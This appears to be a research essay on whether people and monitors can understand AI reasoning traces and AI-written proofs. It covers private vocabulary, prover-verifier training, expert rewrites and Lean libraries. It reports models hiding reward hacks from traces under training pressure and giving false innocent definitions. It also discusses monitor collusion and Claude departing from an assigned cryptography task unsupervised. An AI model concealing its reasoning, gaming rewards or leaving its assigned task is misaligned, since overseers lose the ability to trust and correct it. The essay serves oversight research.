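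AISI's results from December suggest that models are getting better at controlling their reasoning. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions. Models can also have this control before a test exists to measure it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

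Cheng also quotes figures on word use and detection from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

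The model used fewer revealing words rather than stranger ones, so this isn't a case of private vocabulary. But it suggests a way to tell concealment from drift. Drift should change a model's wording on harmless subjects as much as on sensitive ones, while concealment should mainly affect the words that would alarm an overseer. Overseers can't tell which is happening from a single odd phrase, but they might be able to by comparing thousands of traces.

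If a model is hiding its plans, overseers also can't rely on the simplest remedy for drift, which is to ask the model what it meant. The model could give a false but innocent-sounding definition, so overseers would need to check it against something the model doesn't control, such as the record of its actions.

### Can another model read what people cannot?

Models already do most of the monitoring, so a trace that people can't read might still be safe if another model could understand it. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats human readability as a lower bound. It leaves AI readers to later work. *A Concrete Roadmap* suggests that a separate AI system might recover a readable trace from an unreadable one.

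The earlier experiments on odd vocabulary offer mixed and only indirect evidence about oversight. Models could still use compressed text that people couldn't read, but much smaller models tended to get less help from the traces of more accurate models. The evidence is indirect because the reader in these studies had to reach an answer, not spot misbehaviour. A monitor might manage either one without the other, for example by detecting a bad plan in a trace whose calculation it couldn't finish.

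The results for small readers are worrying because each monitor has to read an enormous amount of text, which gives developers a reason to use cheap ones. METR found that models with longer time horizons, which can complete tasks that take people longer, were better both at monitoring and at completing side tasks unnoticed.

A copy of the agent probably shares its vocabulary and so may seem a natural monitor, but it is also the least independent choice. *Transparency Disclosures* lists collusion between monitor and model as one way monitoring can fail, and even without collusion, a copy may share the agent's blind spots. The results for sister models in Sullivan and Koller's arithmetic experiment also suggest that a shared vocabulary is not guaranteed.

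People would also have to check the translation, because a fluent mistranslation could be worse than obvious gibberish. They could hide the agent's later actions from the translator and test whether people can predict those actions from the translation. If the translator says that "the short route" means a faster search method, and the agent then skips its safety test, the translation was wrong.

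### What mathematics can and cannot teach

Examples from mathematics can make unreadable AI reasoning seem less worrying than it is elsewhere, because Lean can check a mathematical result, while other kinds of work have weaker checks or none.

| Kind of work | Check that doesn't require following the reasoning | What an overseer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the statement means what it should |
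| Computer program | Tests | What the program does in situations the tests leave out |
| Scientific experiment | Repeating it | Whether the result supports the conclusion |
| Plan, research advice or safety argument | Usually none until someone acts on it | Nearly everything |

Suppose an AI system advises a company that a new model is safe to release because "the remaining risk is bounded in the settled regime". If "settled regime" means normal use after the first month, the advice doesn't cover the first month. Lean would reject a step in a formal proof that used such a narrow condition to prove a general theorem. No program would reject the advice, so the error will be caught only if a reader asks what "settled regime" means and sees that the conclusion doesn't follow.

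OpenAI similarly argues for monitoring traces because it becomes important to know how a model reached a decision when people can't easily supervise that decision directly. Failing to understand the trace also does the most harm in these situations. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

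Even in mathematics, a proof checker checks only whether the proof is valid. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, doesn't show whether any of the agents that found it did something they shouldn't have, such as using a computer without permission. To find that out, someone has to examine the agents' actions or read their messages, and unfamiliar vocabulary can make those messages hard to understand.

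Some of the methods that mathematicians use with unfamiliar terms should also work outside mathematics. For example, overseers can test a proposed definition by substituting it for the term in a plan, as they would in a proof, although the result is less conclusive. Some new terms are also worth learning, because a model's private term might stand for a useful concept that people lack, as "manifold" did when it was new. According to Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight*, the experts disagreed about the extent and impact of such non-human concepts. If they turn out to be common, overseers will need to study the concepts themselves as well as translate the model's words into familiar ones.

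Reliable checks in mathematics may create a problem elsewhere. They let developers train models to get the right answers without caring about the wording, in the hope that the skills carry over to other work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) notes that many real-world reasoning tasks can't be verified, and cites one study in which this kind of training on mathematics carried over to other fields better than supervised fine-tuning did. Another study found that the benefits spread unevenly. Both studies concern ability rather than style. But if habits of wording spread in the same way, shorthand that is harmless in a Lean-checked proof could appear in a safety argument that nobody can check.

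### Is vocabulary a minor problem beside unwritten reasoning?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the necessary information, the information may be present but hard to understand, or the monitor may make a mistake despite a clear trace. The paper describes the first problem as especially serious, because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt can't help any monitor, however capable.

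There are good reasons to think unfamiliar vocabulary is a smaller problem for oversight than unwritten reasoning. Strange words leave a record that a better monitor might decode later, and many private terms, such as Claude's "9♥-window", aren't hard to decode even now. The best recent measurements, which rose from six minutes to 40 in AISI's tests, concern unwritten reasoning. Nobody has reported that vocabulary has made detection comparably worse.

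That last point is weaker than it looks, since the main monitorability experiments weren't designed to detect such an effect. OpenAI's two proxies, how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its trace, don't measure whether anyone can understand the words. A model's scores on both could stay the same from one year to the next while its traces became much harder to read.

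The balance also depends on the length of the task. The Navier–Stokes run lasted for days, compared with 40 minutes for a competition problem. Models still do their longest work largely in text, where private vocabulary has the most time to build up. Anthropic saw invented jargon mainly during long attempts. If the most dangerous plans are long ones, as Korbak and colleagues suspect, an overseer's ability to understand the text could matter most in the cases where models still have to write their reasoning down.

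For now, unwritten reasoning deserves higher priority, because researchers have measured it growing quickly and translation cannot recover it. But vocabulary still matters, because undefined shorthand can stand for unwritten reasoning. When an agent writes "the second budget suffices", the phrase may refer to a calculation ten pages earlier, which a reader can look up, or to one that the model did internally and never wrote out. The reader can't tell which from the wording. As models become able to do more computation between one token and the next, readers who search for a missing definition will more often find that the model never wrote one.

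## Can models be made to write in terms people know?

Developers can get models to write more readable proofs, but nobody appears to have measured how much any remedy reduces unfamiliar terminology. They can change the instructions, train the model to satisfy a weaker reader, or have an expert or another model rewrite the finished proof. Rewriting by experts has the best record so far. However, a rewritten proof may not show how the model found the result, which is a much greater problem for someone overseeing the model than for someone learning the theorem.

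### Asking for standard terms

The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. It can tell the model to use standard names, to search the literature before coining a term, and to end with a glossary. For the invented terms "starved", "two-shored", "viscosity" and "the second budget", the glossary might look like this:

| Term | Meaning in the proof | Standard name | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starved vertex | Fewer than a tenth of its neighbours lie in A | None found | Keep |
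| Two-shored graph | Its vertices split into two groups, with every edge running between them | Bipartite graph | Replace |
| Viscosity | The largest gap between consecutive entries | Largest gap | Replace |
| Second budget | No definition in the text | Unknown | Write a definition |

A glossary takes little work to write and would expose undefined shorthand, which gives readers the most trouble. Searching for standard names is riskier. Suppose the proof also needs the two groups of a two-shored graph to be the same size. A careless search would still return "bipartite", and substituting that word could turn a true theorem into a false one. If the proof has a Lean version, its author can rule this out by proving that the coined condition and mathlib's condition hold for exactly the same objects.

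No published test of such glossaries seems to exist, and the evidence on prompts in general is mixed. In First Proof, the exposition the referees liked best came from a prompt asking for careful lemmas and scholarly standards, but this was only one problem. In the Euclid experiment, the habit of arguing from first principles persisted when the prompt changed. That result concerns which facts a proof cites, though, and a model's wording may be easier to change than its arguments. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* suggests stronger measures for future experiments, such as fine-tuning models on human proofs or rewarding them for citing established results.

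### Training against a weaker reader

Training could reward readable writing directly if developers had an easy way to score it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a small language model as the reader. They hoped that if a weak model could reliably check a solution, a person could too.

Their method uses two models. The prover writes solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems with known answers. The verifier, which is much smaller, reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be right. The prover has two roles: when "helpful", it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and when "sneaky", it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Training goes in rounds:

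1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions from earlier provers and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Any solution that scores below the batch average loses a point. A solution that scores 3 above the average earns 3 points if it suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and loses 3 if it doesn't.
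3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In the sneaky role, the prover finds ways to make wrong solutions look right, so that the next verifier can learn to reject them. Ideally, training would produce both completeness and soundness, though real models only approximate them. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

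#### What happened with human readers

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. They also tested a prover they had trained only to get the right answer. People judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those it wrote before this training. The solutions had grown longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Sullivan and Koller's arithmetic experiment had no before-and-after comparison, so this is better evidence that training on answers alone can make a model harder to read.

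With the prover–verifier method, people judged solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and more of them were right.

This readability came with lower accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

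The method also depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. When it was ten times smaller than the verifiers that worked, training became unstable. In one sample from that unstable run, the problem asked for the age of a girl's father, and the prover answered 385 dollars instead of 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful naming conventions" but introduced none.

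In that sample, the model seems to imitate careful exposition without explaining anything. *Mathematics in the age of AI* warns of a related danger, that developers could over-optimize exposition. It notes that apparent mistakes in human exposition can help the reader, so a score that penalized every departure from an ideal style might make proofs worse.

These experiments show little about vocabulary. A person with 45 seconds to check some arithmetic needs short, orderly steps, while a mathematician may spend weeks on a proof and have time to learn new terms. The researchers also needed problems with known answers to train the verifier, and open problems have no known answers.

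#### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the accuracy lost in training for readability came from requiring their prover to find the answer and explain it in the same solution. They suggested training one model to solve the problem without restricting its wording and another to turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee trained a solver for accuracy, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. Training rewards the translator for making right answers convincing and penalizes it for making wrong ones convincing.

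| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the single prover may overstate the new method's advantage, because that prover could not reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They ran no test with human readers and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

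Some evidence from stronger models suggests that accuracy and good writing can go together. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that scores proofs on qualities other than correctness. The most accurate models also led on four of its five measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs with the least heavy computation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the most adaptable. These measures are stand-ins for what readers want, though, and a concise proof can still be full of private terms.

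### Experts who rewrite AI proofs

Human experts have turned several AI proofs into papers that other people can read. In the best-documented case, two computer scientists worked on an algorithm that Claude had found for two classic problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

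*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both results come from a faster way to compute selected entries of the product of an N×D matrix and a D×N matrix. The algorithm needs only N²/√D of the product's N² entries.

Suppose D is 65,536, so √D is 256. Computing the selected entries one at a time takes D steps for each, or 256N² in total. Computing the whole product takes roughly N² steps with the best methods, but most of that work goes into entries that nobody needs. The new algorithm follows one of these methods and skips the operations that only contribute to unneeded entries. It takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, or half of N² in this example, ignoring constant factors. (The theorem applies only when N is enormously larger than D.)

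#### What the experts changed

Anthropic gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams the algorithm in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement and with an offer of compensation. They posted their paper on 5 October, so the rewriting took at most five weeks. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, which probably helped them understand this one quickly.

They kept the core of the algorithm but presented it differently and chose new numerical parameters. They cut algebraic language that the argument didn't need and added many missing citations. Claude had invented its own way to connect the matrix algorithm to Exact Triangle, an intermediate problem. They replaced this with connections that other researchers had already published, so specialists could rely on results they knew.

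The finished paper still has coined terms. It calls a matrix product "thin" when D is a small power of N, and it calls the needed entries "wanted". But it defines both words immediately and connects the problem to familiar ones. A reader who knows graph theory can think of the problem as counting triangles, and one who works on data structures can think of it as checking whether two sets overlap. Experts can therefore make a proof much easier to read without removing every new word.

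Here too, the authors say they accepted slightly weaker exponents to simplify the presentation, and they mention ways to improve them.

#### Simpler proofs within days

Experts worked even faster on the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic then released its own proof.

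*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the same week, lists simpler follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali and recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another refutation simpler than the companies' proofs.

O'Donnell and Kintali could simplify the argument because they didn't need the best possible result. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power

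n × (log log n) / √(log n)

steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. As n grows, this exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. A weaker bound with the same property also refutes the hypothesis and may be easier to prove. Experts who know which details the theorem needs can leave out the rest, which removes any terms that existed only to name those details.

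#### Who does the work

These examples are probably not typical, because both results were important enough to attract leading experts, who had good reason to work quickly. If each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release occupied two experts for a month, the total would be 120 years of work for one person.

It can also be hard to find someone willing to write up an AI-generated proof. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) objected to an offer for the fluids specialist Tristan Buckmaster to write the article about one such proof, because this would leave him to digest all of it. theHigherGeometer argued that OpenAI's employees should do this work, and called turning more than 100 pages of AI output into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort".

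*Even more on AI and math* describes its author's experience of reading an AI solution to one of their own open problems. The reading took so long that the author fell behind on other things, and they weren't sure it had improved their intuition. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) argues that mathematicians need time and recognition for finding the useful results, connecting them and explaining them. Idrissi adds that the problem is older than AI, since even five years ago more new papers appeared each day than one person could absorb.

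### Rewriting by models

Models could do much of this work at far lower cost. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help write their paper, make figures and check details, though they took responsibility for the paper. The compact and readable editions of the Riemann hypothesis proof show that a model can also reorganise a huge formal proof.

A rewriting prompt can separate the style of a proof from its content. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one that MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, uses to check whether a proof's style biases the graders. The prompt tells a model to rewrite a proof in precise, formal language without repeating itself, changing the logic or adding claims. The same method could test the effect of terminology, by giving mathematicians two versions of a proof that differ only in their terms.

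A model can make a proof look better than it is. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs that each seem reasonable but lead nowhere, with the key point hidden in a turn of phrase. Polishing can also make a gap harder to notice, for example when an extra assumption appears in a fluent passage. Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for mistakes, but doesn't treat their agreement as proof of correctness, because models can make the same errors.

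People who use AI text can guard against this by rewriting some of it themselves. *From Solvers to Research* describes the mathematician Martin Hairer's practice, which includes looking hard for errors, tracing sources and rewriting the argument in his own words. Putting an argument into your own words usually shows you which terms you don't understand.

#### Walkthroughs of how a model found a proof

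Some documents explain how a model reached its result as well as why the result is true. In the walkthrough that OpenAI published with its ten results of August 2026, for example, a model reconstructed how the results were reached. Readers can check the mathematics, but they would need the original traces to check that the account is accurate. A model could make the account tidier by leaving out a lucky guess or a paper it relied on, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell.

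Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* takes a different approach, combining a timeline of the run with verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning. The excerpts preserve the model's own words, including any private terms, so they are better evidence about its vocabulary. But Anthropic chose which excerpts to publish, so they could still give a misleading picture of it.

### Libraries that fix the names

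Mathematicians can agree on names in advance and put them in a shared library, instead of translating private terms afterwards. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, built one for language generation in the limit, a young field that studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid examples. They formalized work from 30 papers in over 124,000 lines of Lean. AI wrote the code, while people chose what to include and checked it.

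The library shows why shared definitions help. Three of the field's central notions sound alike and differ mainly in what an algorithm's success may depend on:

- In *generation in the limit*, the time until the algorithm stops making mistakes may depend on the language and on the order of the examples.
- In *nonuniform generation*, the number of different examples it needs may depend on the language but not on their order.
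- In *uniform generation*, the same number of examples must be enough for every language in the class.

An author who wrote only "the algorithm eventually succeeds" could mean any of these, but in Lean the author has to choose one. More than half of the library's 252 core declarations appear directly in the formal versions of at least two papers, so many of the names are reused.

Li and Zhang tested whether the library helps models prove new theorems. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol five unpublished theorems and 90 minutes for each attempt. The model produced valid Lean proofs in 79 of 100 attempts with the full library, compared with 48 without it. Without the library, the model failed all 20 attempts at each of two theorems. With it, the model proved one of them every time and the other five times. The average cost of a valid proof fell from $2.76 to $1.95 with the library.

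Shared names can't explain much of this improvement, because the model had the basic definitions in both conditions. The full library added proved lemmas and guides to finding them. A model can build on a shared lemma instead of proving it again. This might also reduce the number of private labels, but the experiment didn't count them.

The reading experiment is more relevant to legibility. In it, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 404 questions about individual papers. It got 70% right with excerpts from the papers and 79% when it also had the relevant Lean definitions and theorems. Unrelated Lean code raised its score by only one point. On 204 questions about a group of five papers, a map of their theorems and the connections between them raised the score from 60% to 71%, while a sham map of the same length made almost no difference.

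The model therefore benefited from the content of the extra material, not just its length. But the study didn't test human readers, and Li and Zhang note that they didn't compare the material with the same information in plain English, which might have helped just as much. A mathematician who can't read Lean might gain a lot from the map but nothing from the code.

#### How a library makes proofs shorter

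*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) draws a comparison with computer programs. Letovsky's doctoral research in the 1980s explored what it means to understand a program, using software that looked for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. For example, it might recognise several lines that add up a list and replace them with a call to "sum". Finding a pattern could require rearranging the program first, without changing what it does.

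Letovsky suggests that an AI proof may likewise have an equivalent version that people would find easier to follow. One measure of how easy a proof is to follow is its length when it can cite a library of known concepts. Suppose a proof cites a 50-line lemma four times, with one line per citation. If the proof has to include the lemma, it takes 54 lines. If the lemma is already in the library, it takes four.

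For the same reason, a standard term costs readers less than a coined one of the same length.

However, length is only a rough guide to readability. For example, the readable edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof is longer than the compact one. Aryal found that removing repetition wouldn't shorten most of the proofs in OpenAI's library very much. Letovsky allows that other criteria may exist, and suggests that being comprehensible may differ from being insightful.

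### Readable accounts and faithful ones

Letovsky's comparison also shows what a rewrite can lose. A cleaned-up program does the same thing as the original, but it doesn't record how the programmer wrote it. If the programmer copied part of it from a competitor, the clean version might contain no trace of that. A rewritten proof can likewise be correct and clear without showing how the model found it.

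Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of the translations on their test problems did. This definition is reasonable for arithmetic, where the researchers can check the answer against the correct one. But every proof of a theorem ends with the same theorem, so a translator could discard the model's argument, write a completely different proof and still count as faithful.

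The different proof may be better for someone who wants to learn the theorem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced part of Claude's argument with known results. This helped their readers, who can check the new proof without knowing the original.

An overseer also needs to know about any departure from the assigned task, even one that leads to an important discovery. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead developed an algorithm for the problem whose difficulty was supposed to keep them secure, first for average cases and then for the worst case, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The proof contains no sign that Claude departed from its task. Readers know only because they added a section on how the result came about.

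A clear derivation in standard terms could likewise come from a file of solutions that the agent had no permission to read. A reader could discover this only from the original reasoning trace or a record of the agent's actions.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning trace to be readable could limit its performance and make it more likely to hide its intentions. This is a good reason to improve the write-up and leave the trace alone. If a separate model writes the readable version, developers can reward clear prose without training the trace to be readable. Overseers then have to deal with any private terms in the trace.

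Faithfulness also matters for credit. A rewritten proof can cite the standard source for an idea even if the model took it from a lesser-known paper. Researchers could test for this by giving a model a paper that contains a useful trick, asking it for a proof, and then asking another model to write a walkthrough from the first model's trace. If the trace shows that the first model used the paper but the walkthrough presents the trick as new, the walkthrough is unfaithful, even if it explains the proof well.

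Students who want to learn how to find proofs are in a similar position. *From Solvers to Research* notes that Timothy Gowers emphasizes the steps of discovery that finished proofs commonly omit. A reconstructed account of how a model found a proof might still teach a student a useful approach, even if the model never followed it. But it would be poor evidence of how models do mathematics, and a student who copied the method might find that it works less smoothly than the account suggests.
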